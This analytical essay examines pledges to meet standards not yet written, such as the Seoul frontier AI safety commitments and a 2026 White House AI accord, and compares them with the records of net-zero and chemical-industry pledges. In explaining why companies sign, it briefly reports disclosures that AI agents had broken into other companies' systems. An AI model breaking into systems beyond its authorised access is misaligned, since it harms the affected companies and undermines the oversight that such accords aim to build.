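# Commitments to standards that do not yet exist, and how to hold signatories to them

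## What an open-ended commitment leaves unsaid

An open-ended commitment is a pledge to meet a standard, code or threshold that nobody has written yet. Chemical companies joined an industry safety programme before their trade associations had finished its codes, and companies in many industries promised to reach net-zero emissions before anyone had settled what a corporate net-zero target should contain. In May 2024, sixteen AI developers made a similar pledge, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, at the AI Seoul Summit, which the UK and South Korea hosted. They promised to name, by the next summit in France, the point at which a risk from their most advanced models would be intolerable.

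Such a pledge can fail at two stages. The first is delivery, which means publishing the promised standard on time and with the promised content. The second is application, which is what the signatory does once the standard exists. Follow-through means both. A company can publish a good standard by the deadline and then ignore it, or carefully apply a standard that requires almost nothing.

### Vague, open-ended and checkable promises

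A vague promise does not provide for a future standard. In the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul AI Business Pledge* (2024), technology companies "acknowledge our roles and responsibilities in fostering the AI industry ecosystem" and affirm the importance of safety, innovation and inclusivity. Those sentences don't require any later document, so a signatory can never miss a deadline for one.

Unlike an open-ended commitment, a promise to meet an existing standard can be checked on the day of signing by anyone with access to the facts. The Seoul commitments include something close to this. In AGORA's archived copy of the text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the companies affirm that they will implement "current best practices". These include red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, and giving users a way to tell whether sound or pictures come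 from an AI. Whether a company does these things is a yes-or-no question. The same list also includes two vague promises, to "work toward information sharing" and to help with the world's greatest challenges.

The same document contains the open-ended promise to publish thresholds, so the classification applies to individual sentences, not whole agreements. The test is what evidence would show that the signatory had failed. If that evidence could exist today, the standard exists. If it could exist only after somebody publishes something, the commitment is open-ended. If no evidence could ever show failure, the promise is vague. A commitment can also change class. It becomes a promise to meet an existing standard once that standard is published, or a vague promise if the standard-writer quietly gives up.

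### Six questions to put to a pledge

1. **What is missing?** Find the word that has no content yet ("thresholds", "minimum standards"), then list every other clause that depends on it.
2. **Who writes it?** Separate the people who give advice from whoever has the last word.
3. **By when?** The answer may be a calendar date, an event, or nothing.
4. **What applies until then?** Look for an interim rule, and for a default, which is what applies if the deadline passes and no standard has appeared.
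5. **Who judges?** Somebody has to decide whether the published standard is good enough, and later whether the signatory has met it. These need not be the same person.
6. **What follows a failure?** Look for a consequence in the text itself, since an outside consequence depends on someone else's choosing to act.

### The Seoul commitments, question by question

In paragraph II, the companies promise to set out thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", but the paragraph does not specify those thresholds. The companies also promise to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold and to monitor how close it is. Tech Monitor reported at the time that the parties had not agreed on a common and precise definition of the thresholds. The text also has smaller gaps, since it defines "frontier AI" and "home governments" but not "severe" or "adequately".

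Paragraph IV depends entirely on paragraph II. It commits the companies to explicit processes for a model whose risks meet or exceed the thresholds. They may continue to develop and deploy the model only if they assess that the remaining risk would stay below the thresholds. "In the extreme", they will not develop or deploy a model at all if no mitigation can keep its risk below them. The UK government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, gives this promise its own bullet point at the top, and quotes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio welcoming it as a commitment to halt models that present extreme risks. But on the day of signing, a company that had published no thresholds could have released any model without breaking paragraph IV, so the strongest sentence in the document did not yet constrain it.

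The phrase "would be deemed intolerable" leaves open who sets the thresholds. According to the law firm Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* (2024), each company's framework gives the thresholds at which that company itself deems a risk intolerable. Governments and other "trusted actors" contribute, but the company decides. The companies "will" set out thresholds, but these "should" reflect outside input, "should" align with international agreements that bind the home government, and "should" come with an explanation and specific examples. On a strict reading, a company that consulted nobody would have ignored a recommendation without breaking its commitment.

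The deadline is an event, "the upcoming AI Summit in France", which the press release placed in early 2025. An event is a weaker deadline than a date because it can be moved. This deadline is also unclear for companies that joined late. MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai joined on 7 February 2025, the week before the summit. The change log on the official page, the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), records the added names and no other change. The text can be read as giving the four a few days to write a safety framework (a published document on how a developer will assess and limit severe risks) or as giving them no deadline. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve companies had published a framework by December 2025.

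Until a company published its thresholds, the closest thing to an interim rule was the list of current best practices, which contains no condition under which a company must stop. There were also no default thresholds to bind a company that missed the summit deadline until it published its own.

The standard can also change after delivery. Because the science is still developing, the companies' approaches "as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII" may "evolve in the future", provided that they explain the change and their reasons in public updates. That range includes paragraph II, so a company may publish a threshold, approach it, and then raise it, without anyone's consent or advance notice. There is still a decent argument for the clause, because a threshold written in 2024 from thin evidence might be too high or too low, and a pledge that locked in the error would be worse. But the clause does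 not distinguish between correcting a threshold and retreating from it.

The most useful sentence for judging compliance is the last one, in a note after the definitions: "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached." A critic can cite it against a framework that is published on time but has thresholds too loose to test. The note does not specify who should be able to make the assessment. Under paragraph VIII, companies explain "how, if at all," outsiders take part in assessing risks, the adequacy of the framework and the company's adherence to it, so a company that answered "not at all" would comply. In paragraph VII, companies promise public transparency about implementation, except where releasing details would increase risk or would divulge sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. Home governments should still receive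 the fuller version, "as appropriate".

Paragraph VI commits the companies to internal accountability, roles and resources, but no clause in the text sets a consequence for a company that lacks a framework or crosses a threshold.

### Two more pledges under the same questions

Governments made an open-ended commitment of their own in Seoul, one day after the companies. In the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union plan to work together to identify thresholds at which risks would be severe without mitigation, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the French summit. Each part of that phrase makes the commitment harder to break, since an ambition can go unmet without anyone having broken a promise. The UK government's press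 release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, uses firmer language than the statement, describing the countries as "agreeing for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds", so anyone who follows a pledge should work from the signed wording. The companies' thresholds were supposed to align with international agreements, but both sets of thresholds had the same summit as their target date, so the companies could not have waited to see what the governments proposed.

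Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed the White House accord of 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control for frontier models: internal controls on capabilities and alignment, an internal team to check them, an external auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, so the missing standard is the content of those controls. The September text had no dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines that followed on 3 December, after the companies met the administration's AI task force. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form the internal team, hire an auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls. By 31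 January 2027, it is to have "minimum internal standards" for the controls in place.

The auditors are due a month before the standards they will audit against, and Stan notes that they have no deadline for finishing. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the companies "will aim" to have the board committee review compliance by 31 January, the day the minimum standards are due. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball found no enforcement mechanism for the commitments, which President Trump called "morally binding".

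### Four types of standard-writer

Sorting open-ended commitments by who writes the missing standard gives four types:

- **The signatory writes it**, as each company does under paragraph II of the Seoul commitments.
- **The signatory's association writes it**, as chemical trade associations did with the codes of their Responsible Care programme.
- **An outside body writes it**, as the Science Based Targets initiative did for companies that had already promised it a net-zero target.
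- **A government writes it**, as US agencies were to do by 1 August 2026 when, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, they had to set the threshold for a "covered frontier model" in a voluntary scheme.

Who writes the standard suggests how the commitment might fail. A signatory that writes its own knows its costs and technology best, but also has the most to gain from a lenient standard. Its thresholds may also be impossible to compare with a rival's. Yi Zeng, a Chinese researcher who commented on the Seoul commitments in the UK press release, wanted thresholds to be "interoperable", so that they would ensure safety "not only for the self, but also for others". An association gives its members a single standard, but needs the consent of the members who would find it most expensive to meet. If an outside body or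 a government writes the standard, the signatory no longer controls how demanding it is, so the more likely failures are delay or the signatory withdrawing when it learns how much compliance would cost.

Many pledges mix the types. Under the White House accord, each company writes its own minimum internal standards, the companies write shared standards together, and the signatories acknowledge that a legislature might eventually codify the measures. The key question in such cases is who could finalize the text even if everyone else objected, as each company could at Seoul regardless of the input it took.

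### Why anyone signs before there is a text

Signatories most readily cite uncertain science as their reason for leaving standards undefined. Anna Makanju of OpenAI said in the Seoul press release that her company was particularly glad of the emphasis on "refining approaches alongside the science". In their own statement, the ministers acknowledged a need for more empirical data on certain risks. Uncertainty is a good reason where it exists, and it did at least partly exist in 2024, but it does less to explain why a pledge sets no date for defining the standards.

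Leaving standards undefined can also help negotiators reach agreement quickly and get more parties to sign. The Seoul summit came six months after the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in England, and the White House accord is two pages long. Negotiators who had insisted on agreed thresholds would probably have left both meetings with no agreement. They would also have lost participants. The sixteen Seoul signatories included companies from China, the United Arab Emirates, South Korea, France and the United States. Freshfields considered the presence of both Chinese and American companies particularly significant because the two countries regulate technology so differently.

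Companies also have a reputational reason to sign. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), a Reuters report, describes the White House accord alongside disclosures that AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other companies' systems. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll nine days before the signing, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought it would be good to slow development. Companies can respond to that worry immediately by signing, well before they have to meet a standard.

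Critics suspect that companies sign such pledges to head off regulation, and the evidence is mixed. Duball describes the White House accord as a stopgap for federal legislation, which Trump opposes. Several people who welcomed the Seoul commitments expected them to promote regulation. Dan Hendrycks, then safety adviser to xAI, said that they helped to lay "the foundation for concrete domestic regulation", and Bengio thought that regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany them. The critics and supporters could both be right about different signatories, and readers cannot tell a signatory's motive from the wording of a pledge.

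### Incomplete contracts and cheap talk

Economists call a contract incomplete when the parties cannot foresee every situation, or cannot describe it in terms that a court could verify. Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart argued in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986) that what matters in the gaps is who holds the residual rights of control, meaning the right to decide whatever the contract leaves open. In an open-ended commitment, whoever writes the missing standard holds that right. Leaving a gap can be reasonable, because a bad rule written too early can do more harm than a good rule written late. But in a commercial contract, each side can withhold something if the other fills the gap selfishly, and a court may step in. The Seoul commitments have no counterparty, so the "may evolve" clause in effect lets a signatory revise its own terms without anyone else's agreement.

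Economists use the term "cheap talk" for messages that are free to send and bind nobody. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), showed that such messages can still inform, but that they carry less information as the interests of sender and listener diverge. At Seoul, a company that intended strict thresholds and one that intended none could sign the same sentence equally easily, so the list of signatories did little to distinguish them. OpenAI already had a framework from the year before, so signing required little more of it. Differences between the companies begin to show when they deliver the promised texts.

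Signing still has some value. If each developer would accept caution provided that its rivals did, a joint statement can help them coordinate. A signature also makes it easier to notice when a company later says nothing. Ben Garfinkel of the Centre for the Governance of AI expected the Seoul commitments to help the public "judge whether individual companies are doing enough", which is possible only for companies that have promised something.

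### An illustration: what changes when the signatory sets the bar

A small model shows how much authorship matters. It is an illustration, and the numbers are invented. Suppose that a signatory keeps a promise when the cost of compliance, *c*, is below the chance of detection, *p*, times the penalty for a breach, *F*:

*c* < *p* × *F*

Stronger enforcement works when the standard is fixed. Suppose an outside body has written a strict standard that costs $20 million to meet. If a breach has a 40% chance of being detected and the penalty is $30 million, a breach costs $12 million on average, so the signatory breaks the standard. Doubling the penalty raises the average cost of a breach to $24 million, so the signatory complies.

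Now suppose the signatory writes the standard. It can choose a lenient text that costs $2 million to meet, a moderate one that costs $8 million, or the strict one that costs $20 million. It chooses the lenient text and complies fully, but its conduct hardly changes. Doubling the penalty has no effect because the signatory would never have had to pay it.

To move the choice, some cost has to fall on the text itself when it appears, such as public criticism or lost customers. Say that this costs $9 million for the lenient text, $1 million for the middling one and nothing for the strict one. With the original penalty, the totals in millions of dollars are these:

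| Text the signatory writes | Cost of meeting it | Cost of criticism | Total if it keeps the promise | Total if it breaks the promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 2 | 9 | 11 | 21 |
| Middling | 8 | 1 | 9 | 13 |
| Strict | 20 | 0 | 20 | 12 |

The cheapest course is now to write the middling text and comply with it, which costs $9 million. Scrutinizing the text at delivery produced this result, which doubling the penalty for breach could not do.

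The signatory can still escape by writing nothing. If missing the deadline costs it less than $9 million, writing nothing is its best choice, and harsh reviews of weak texts will make that choice more attractive. A drafter who wants the standard written also has to make missing the deadline expensive.

The model leaves out companies that want a strict standard for its own sake. It also treats the chance of detection as fixed, although whoever writes the standard can change that chance through the wording. Suppose a text sounds strict but has no measurable threshold, and this cuts the chance of detection from 40% to 10%. Critics would respond to it as they would to the strict text, but breaking it would cost $3 million on average, less than any total in the table. The Seoul note on thresholds that people can assess guards against this, but it is phrased as a recommendation ("should").

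## What to expect: the record of net-zero pledges

Corporate climate policy offers the closest precedent for the Seoul commitments. Hundreds of companies promised to meet a net-zero standard before it existed, and enough time has passed to count how many did. In June 2019, the Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi), which checks companies' climate targets against climate science, opened a campaign called Business Ambition for 1.5°C. Companies could promise to set targets for the next five to ten years in line with limiting global warming to 1.5°C, for which SBTi had released the tools that spring. Or they could promise to reach net-zero emissions by 2050, with near-term targets along the way. SBTi had no standard yet for a corporate net-zero target, so every company that chose net zero made an open-ended commitment to a standard that SBTi still had to write.

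### The signatures came first

SBTi began work on the missing standard in September 2020, fifteen months into the campaign, with a paper on what net zero should mean for a company. Over 270 companies had already pledged to reach net zero, according to *Science Based Targets initiative launches process to develop first science-based global standard*, a release from WRI, one of SBTi's partners. SBTi published the finished standard on 28 October 2021. UN Global Compact's *SBTi launches world-first net-zero corporate standard* (2021) counted more than 600 net-zero pledges under the campaign that day. Only seven companies, all from a pilot scheme, had a validated target. Writing for SBTi in *The SBTi Net-Zero Standard*, Watson (2021) said that until then companies had "no way of knowing" whether their targets were adequate.

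The standard turned out to be strict, requiring most companies to cut emissions by 90–95% before 2050 and balance the rest with carbon removals. The cuts covered emissions from a company's own processes (scope 1), the energy it buys (scope 2), and its suppliers and the users of its products (scope 3). A company that signed in 2019 expecting to offset much of its footprint would have learned two years later that it could not.

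SBTi also tightened its requirements for near-term targets after companies had signed. Under SBTi's *Business Ambition for 1.5°C Guidelines and Frequently Asked Questions* (2021), a company that chose net zero could at first submit near-term targets in line with warming of "well below 2°C". From 15 July 2022, SBTi accepted only 1.5°C targets for scopes 1 and 2, even from companies that had joined under the looser rule.

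Companies had 24 months from signing to submit their near-term targets. Under the same rule, the earliest signatories would have had to submit net-zero targets by June 2021, four months before the standard existed. SBTi instead counted the 24 months from January 2022, when it began validating net-zero targets, so the deadline became 31 January 2024. Banks and other financial firms were still waiting for their own net-zero standard and were to have up to 24 months from its launch.

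### From quiet deletion to a public mark

For most of this period, a company that missed its deadline simply disappeared from SBTi's public list. Many companies avoided missing theirs because SBTi could waive or extend deadlines. *A Dynamic, Survivorship Bias-Free View on Science-Based Targets* (Kaspereit, 2025) traces three versions of SBTi's policy on lapsed commitments. The December 2018 version let SBTi waive the deadline for a company that showed "good faith", and the April 2020 version gave essentially every company another twelve months.

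Under its *Commitment Compliance Policy* (2022), SBTi stopped granting case-by-case extensions from 31 January 2023 and began marking lapsed pledges "Commitment removed" instead of deleting them. Companies whose deadlines had already passed got a grace period until 31 July 2023. SBTi had announced the policy in November 2022, and any company that asked to leave before it took effect could still have its pledge deleted without being marked.

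SBTi marked the first large batch of businesses in August 2023. edie's *Business giants named and shamed for flouting science-based targets pledges* counted more than 100, including Amazon. The campaign's net-zero signatories had a later deadline, January 2024, and on 7 March SBTi marked those that had missed it.

The campaign had no visible penalty for failure until more than three years after the first companies signed, and that penalty was embarrassment. It may still have had some effect. According to SBTi's *Business Ambition for 1.5°C Campaign Final report* (2024), 9% of the companies that had promised targets submitted them in the last three months before the January deadline. SBTi was also sending repeated reminders in those months, so these submissions cannot all be attributed to the penalty.

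### 239, 284 or "more than 200"

Several counts of the removals circulated in March 2024, and they measure different things. SBTi analysed 971 of the 1,045 companies that had joined the campaign and found that 284 had lost a commitment of some kind. The accompanying announcement, *Final campaign evaluation report published, including commitments removed* (2024), gave 239, which covers only net-zero commitments. Stone's *'Commitment removed'* reported more than 200 companies with short-term or net-zero commitments removed, which is consistent with either count. Kaspereit's figure of 245 covers SBTi's whole list, not just the campaign.

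| Number | What it counts | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| 284 | Campaign companies that lost any commitment, near-term or net-zero | 971 companies analysed (29%) |
| 239 | Campaign companies that lost a net-zero commitment | 590 net-zero pledges (40.5%) |
| 153 | Campaign companies with no target either set or in validation | 971 companies analysed (16%) |
| 245 | Companies on SBTi's whole list that had lost a long-term commitment by March 2024, where Kaspereit could match them to financial data | No comparable total |

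The report also prints 235 in one place, but it gives 351 successes among 590 net-zero pledges, which leaves 239, the same as the announcement. Of the 971 companies, 818 had at least one target set or in validation and 284 had lost a commitment, so at least 131 must be in both groups.

For an open-ended commitment, the relevant failure rate is 239 out of 590, or about 40%. The true rate is probably a little higher, because SBTi counted companies still in validation as successes and left out about 75 others. Some of those had merged or were waiting for a method for their sector, but others had withdrawn silently before the marks began. If all 75 had made net-zero pledges and abandoned them, the rate would be 314 out of 665, or 47%.

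Many of the same companies managed their near-term targets, for which a method existed when they signed. The missing standard doesn't explain the whole difference, because net zero also demands more over a longer period, and SBTi points out that few companies plan that far ahead. Still, 40% is a reasonable starting estimate for a pledge to meet an outside body's standard that turns out to be strict. SBTi delivered the standard, and the companies that failed did so at the first step of applying it, when they had to submit a target that met it.

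### Why companies missed the deadline

Supply chains were the largest obstacle. In SBTi's survey of participants in February 2024, 54% of respondents named scope 3 as a barrier to a net-zero target, and 53% named uncertainty about future technology. A company can buy cleaner electricity itself, but it can only press its suppliers to do the same. One respondent said that a supplier programme takes time to build, suppliers take longer to act, and emissions take longer still to fall.

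Only about a quarter of the companies replied to the survey, and 84% of those already had some kind of target, so it mostly records the problems of companies that had partly succeeded. SBTi sent a separate form to companies that had missed the deadline, and 62 answered. Their top reason was that the net-zero standard "had not been published", ahead of doubts about reaching the target and scope 3. This is an odd explanation for missing a deadline in January 2024, because the standard had been out for 27 months by then. It makes more sense as a complaint about having signed without knowing what the standard would require.

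Other failures had little to do with emissions. Staff had left, and some companies claimed not to have known about the pledge until SBTi's final reminders. At least one company updated its near-term target without realizing that its net-zero commitment was about to expire. Several, including some airlines, blamed the lack of guidance for their sector. Resources may have mattered too. All 20 Finnish and 11 Italian companies set targets, compared with 6 of 13 from China and 5 of 18 from Pakistan.

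Some companies left deliberately. Kaspereit notes that Standard Chartered, HSBC, ABN Amro and BNP Paribas withdrew their SBTi commitments in 2023, and that the business press reported they gave similar reasons, such as that the targets would stop them from financing fossil fuels that were still needed. Such withdrawals are an expected risk when an outside body writes the standard.

A "Commitment removed" mark did not always mean that a company had dropped its climate target. About 60% of the companies that lost a net-zero commitment had a near-term target, and 92% of the 62 that filled in the form still intended to submit. Stone lists Microsoft, Unilever and Procter & Gamble among the companies affected. Microsoft had its own public aim of becoming carbon negative by 2030, which SBTi had no power to cancel. Based on conversations with some of the companies, edie's *Why are businesses struggling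 to verify their science-based net-zero targets?* concluded that they were "almost certainly" facing more complex problems rather than ditching their targets.

That is partly fair, but these companies promised validated targets. Kaspereit found that some companies that had disappeared from the list still described their targets as aligned with science-based guidelines while avoiding any mention of SBTi approval. The mark is good evidence that a company failed to meet the promised standard by the deadline, but one has to read its later reports to find out whether it also gave up its own goal.

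### What deletion did to the data

Before 2023, SBTi routinely deleted lapsed pledges from its list. The resulting survivorship bias makes the early record look better than it was. In an invented example, 100 companies sign, 60 get a target validated and 40 let the pledge lapse. If SBTi deletes 25 of those 40, a researcher who downloads the list afterwards will find 60 successes among 75 companies and report a success rate of 80% instead of 60%.

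Kaspereit measured the problem by rebuilding SBTi's list month by month from 2015 to 2024, using 1,379 old copies from the Internet Archive. For the worst combination of download date and study period, a single copy of the list missed 25.3% of the companies that belonged in it. Kaspereit also reviewed 20 earlier studies that used SBTi data and classed ten as exposed to the bias.

Few companies seem to have used the chance to leave unmarked before the new policy took effect. The number of silently absent companies rose only from 68 to 79 in February 2023. The companies that SBTi marked were disproportionately large. By September 2024, their combined market value was $6.7 trillion, more than a tenth of that of all the listed companies that had ever joined.

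SBTi's record includes growth in targets as well as the removals. Before the campaign, there were 315 approved targets. In August 2023, S&P Global reported that 5,734 companies had promised to set targets and that 3,239 of them had done so. By 2026, more than 11,000 companies had set targets, according to SBTi's *The new Corporate Net-Zero Standard Version 2.0*. This growth does not give a success rate for pledges, because companies may submit a target without first pledging to set one.

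It is less clear whether validated targets lead to lower emissions. One study Kaspereit reviewed, by Patrick Bolton and Marcin Kacperczyk, found that companies cut emissions after making commitments, but the effect was small and the companies that committed tended to have lower emissions already. Another, by Berg and co-authors, found no evidence of later cuts after controlling for whether a company had outside assurance.

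### Targets that ended in silence

The best evidence on what happens when a target falls due is a 2025 study in *Nature Climate Change* by Xiaoyan Jiang, Shawn Kim and Shirley Lu. They examined 1,041 companies with emissions targets that ended in 2020. Each company knew its target from the start, so the study shows only how companies act on a target that is already defined. According to the abstract posted by Lu (2025), 633 companies (61%) met their targets, 88 (9%) failed, and 320 (31%) "disappeared", meaning that the researchers could find no outcome.

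Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025) cites Finnair as an example of a company whose target disappeared. In 2017, Finnair promised to cut its emissions intensity by about 17% by 2020. When 2020 came, its financial statements did not mention that target, but the airline had set new ones for 2025 and 2045.

Companies that did not report an outcome did worse than those that did. For 117 of the 320 non-reporting companies, which had promised absolute cuts, the researchers could work out the result from emissions data, and 63% would have missed their targets. Only about 12% of the companies that reported an outcome had missed theirs. If the 63% held for all 320, which is a guess, about 290 of the 1,041 companies would have failed, or 28% instead of the 9% on record.

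The failures drew little attention. In a summary of their working paper, *Accountability of Corporate Emissions Reduction Targets*, Lu, Kim and Jiang report searching two news databases and finding coverage of only three of the 88 failed companies, all of which had acknowledged the failure themselves. They found no coverage of vanished targets. Of the 78 failed companies whose sustainability reports they could find, 26 acknowledged falling short, and only 16 said so in plain words such as "missing" the target. Failure brought no significant change in share prices, media sentiment or environmental ratings, although announcing the targets had improved sentiment and ratings.

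A company can therefore get most of the public reward for a pledge on the day it signs. If it later fails to meet the pledge, it faces almost no consequences for staying silent but risks bad press by disclosing the failure.

### The banks that wrote their own targets

The Net-Zero Banking Alliance let its signatories set their own targets under shared guidelines. The UN Environment Programme's finance initiative (UNEP FI) convened the alliance in April 2021, and member banks promised to align their financing with net zero by 2050. UNEP FI's *Net-Zero Banking Alliance 2024 Progress Report* (2024) includes a notice that members "retain their own discretion" in setting targets.

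Each bank had precise deadlines that depended on when it joined. Usher and Bashir (2024), who headed UNEP FI and the Alliance's steering group, list them: first targets within 18 months of joining, a plan for meeting them 12 months after that, and targets for all or most carbon-intensive sectors within 36 months of joining. By the end of May 2024, 97% of the 122 banks whose first targets were due had set them. Nearly two-thirds of the 91 whose plans were due had published them, and around four-fifths of the 50 whose full set of targets was due had completed it.

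SBTi's companies had to satisfy an outside examiner and the banks did not, which may help explain why the banks' delivery rate was 97% while only 60% of the companies met their net-zero pledges. This fits the earlier illustration of a signatory that sets its own standard. The banks' targets also varied in the sectors they covered. Of the 62 banks that had published targets by September 2022, BankTrack, a campaign group, found that 45 had one for power generation. And because the percentages cover current members, a bank that had resigned would no longer count as a failure.

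Resignations soon became the main problem. The Alliance, which had nearly 150 members at its peak, began losing them in late 2024, after Donald Trump's election, according to AFP's *UN-backed climate banking alliance ceases operations* (2025). The departures began in the United States and spread to Canada (ESG Dive, 2025). Some US lawmakers alleged that membership broke antitrust rules. The Alliance issued more flexible guidance in April 2025, as Argus Media's *Members vote to wrap up net zero banking initiative* (2025) recounts. Jessop (2025) reported on 3 October that members had nonetheless voted to wind it up immediately, leaving only its guidance in place.

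The Alliance closed before some of its members' promises fell due, so it could not check whether they were kept. Banks with large capital-markets businesses had until November 2025 to add emissions from those businesses to their targets, and 23 newer members had until the end of that year to publish targets and plans.

Sierra Club's *US Banks Quit Climate Alliances and Targets* reports that by March 2025 Wells Fargo had abandoned its climate goals, but the five other major US banks still had theirs. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, considered the remaining targets too weak to meet global climate goals. As with the SBTi removals, leaving the body that oversees a pledge is different from abandoning the pledge, but a bank that has left will find it easier to abandon its pledge.

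### Version 2.0: the standard changes again

SBTi published version 2.0 of its Corporate Net-Zero Standard on 11 June 2026, relaxing the requirement that companies had found hardest. *SBTi Corporate Net-Zero Standard 2.0*, a summary by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond, says that long-term targets for scope 3 and for net zero are now optional. Business Chief's *SBTi Launches New Corporate Net Zero Standard* reports that companies can now choose between methods, where previously there was a single approach. BDO's *SBTi releases final Corporate Net-Zero Standard 2.0* explains that the standard also includes a "best-efforts" approach, which recognizes that outside factors can slow a company's progress.

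NewClimate Institute (2026), a research group that has long criticized SBTi, objects that so much flexibility makes targets hard to compare. It also notes that SBTi dropped a draft rule requiring large electricity users to match their consumption with low-carbon power hour by hour, phased in from 2030. The final version only requires them to report how much they match.

SBTi added some checks in exchange. A company's top leadership must now approve its targets, and BDO sees more emphasis on how companies carry out, track and communicate them. SBTi had also proposed that companies make a public net-zero commitment, but left this out of the final text. SBTi's chief technical officer described the aim as moving companies beyond setting targets to implementing them (S&P Global, 2026). SBTi had surveyed 323 companies and run pilot tests with 50, so it had reason to think the old rules required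 promises that many companies could not honestly make.

SBTi's *The Corporate Net-Zero Standard V2.0 Is Here* gives 1 February 2027 as the first date for validation under the new version. A company that lost its net-zero commitment in 2024 because of scope 3 may then be able to return with a target that omits the long-term part. So far, SBTi has changed a company's status from "Commitment removed" to "Targets set" once it validates a target. If it keeps doing so, the public list could show the same status for a company that met the strict standard on time and one that waited for a looser standard. A tracker should therefore record which version each company met, and when.

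SBTi tightened its demands after companies had signed, and five years later it loosened them. Companies that promise to meet an outside body's standard take the risk that it will become stricter or weaker. The public shares that risk, since it may have praised a promise that later came to require less.

### Without a tonne of carbon

Much of this evidence exists only because climate policy has an agreed unit. SBTi could translate a 1.5°C limit into an annual cut of 4.2% in a company's emissions. Because companies kept reporting tonnes after their targets vanished, Jiang and her co-authors could work out that those targets would have failed. AI developers have no such unit for dangerous capability. Two of them could promise to act before a model gives serious help to someone building a biological weapon, then use different tests and different passing scores. If one quietly dropped its threshold,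 outsiders would have no yearly data showing whether its models had crossed it. Checking an AI pledge therefore depends more on the developer's own disclosure, and disclosure is the weakest part of the climate record.

The evidence on deadlines, deletions and departures applies better to AI because it doesn't depend on how anyone measures emissions. The comparison between SBTi's companies and the banks is probably the most useful for AI, since the Seoul signatories, like the banks, write their own standards. Many signatories still had no published framework at the end of 2025, so writing their own standards evidently doesn't guarantee that they will deliver. The banks had a secretariat that tracked a separate deadline for each member and published the totals, while the Seoul signatories had a summit date but no one assigned to do this work.

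The next test will come in January 2027, when the minimum internal standards under the White House accord are due. Most companies will probably have something in place on time, because there are so few of them, the press is watching closely and the date is fixed. The banks' 97% figure is no reason to expect those standards to be demanding.

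## What to expect: the record of industry codes written after signing

The net-zero pledges are good evidence of how many companies meet a standard that arrives late, but poor evidence of whether signing changes what they do. Industry codes are better evidence of that. The US chemical industry's Responsible Care programme dates from the 1980s, and American plants have had to report their toxic emissions for nearly all of that time, so economists can compare members with non-members. The international code for private security companies and the European Union's code against online disinformation are younger and much harder to measure, but they show what happens to a list of signatories when the part that was missing at signing is added.

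| | Responsible Care | Private security code | EU disinformation code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 1988–89 | November 2010 | June 2022 |
| Missing at signing | Management codes, outside checks | Oversight body, certification | Indicators of the code's overall effect |
| Standard-writer | The trade association | Companies, governments and civil society groups | The signatories, in a task force with the European Commission |
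| Time taken | Years for the codes, about 17 years for compulsory certification | Just under three years for the oversight body | 15 months for a pilot |
| Who stayed | Nearly everyone, and membership grew | About 135 companies joined the new body, out of 708 signatories | Most signatories, but Twitter left within a year |
| Change in conduct | No faster fall in pollution, probably fewer accidents | No good measure | No before-and-after measure |

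### Responsible Care: principles first, auditors last

In 1984, an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) cites figures showing that favourable opinion of the industry in the US fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. People did not distinguish one chemical company from another unless they lived within a few miles of a plant. A company could spend heavily on safety and still lose public trust because of a competitor's accident, so the big companies had a reason to want everyone else to improve.

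Their trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, dates the programme to 1988, when it made participation a condition of membership. King and Lenox date the members' ratification to October 1989. The programme began with ten guiding principles. Six codes of management practice followed, containing more than 100 practices on subjects from emergency planning to what customers do with the products. The Pollution Prevention Code, in the copy published as *Responsible Care*, is to be implemented together with "current and future Codes of Management Practices", so a company that adopted it also accepted codes that had not yet been written.

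Codes could take many years to come into effect. SOCMA, a partner association for makers of speciality chemicals, joined Responsible Care in 1990 and activated the sixth and final code in September 1999, according to Adhesives & Sealants Industry's *SOCMA Adopts Revised Responsible Care Guiding Principles*. It encouraged members to have the practices in place within five years of activation, so the target for the last code was 2004, fourteen years after SOCMA joined.

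The codes required companies to run certain programmes and employ certain specialists, but set no limits on pollution. The Pollution Prevention Code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" and left the amount to each company. King and Lenox point out that a company could comply by redesigning its production process or using less paper in its offices.

The association also did little to check members' progress. Each company assessed itself once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. Nash reports in *Industry Codes of Practice* that there was at first no deadline for implementation, and that only a consultant who added up the totals knew how any individual member was doing. From 1994 a company could ask a verification team to visit, but the team would check only that, for example, a plan for transport accidents existed, not whether the plan would work.

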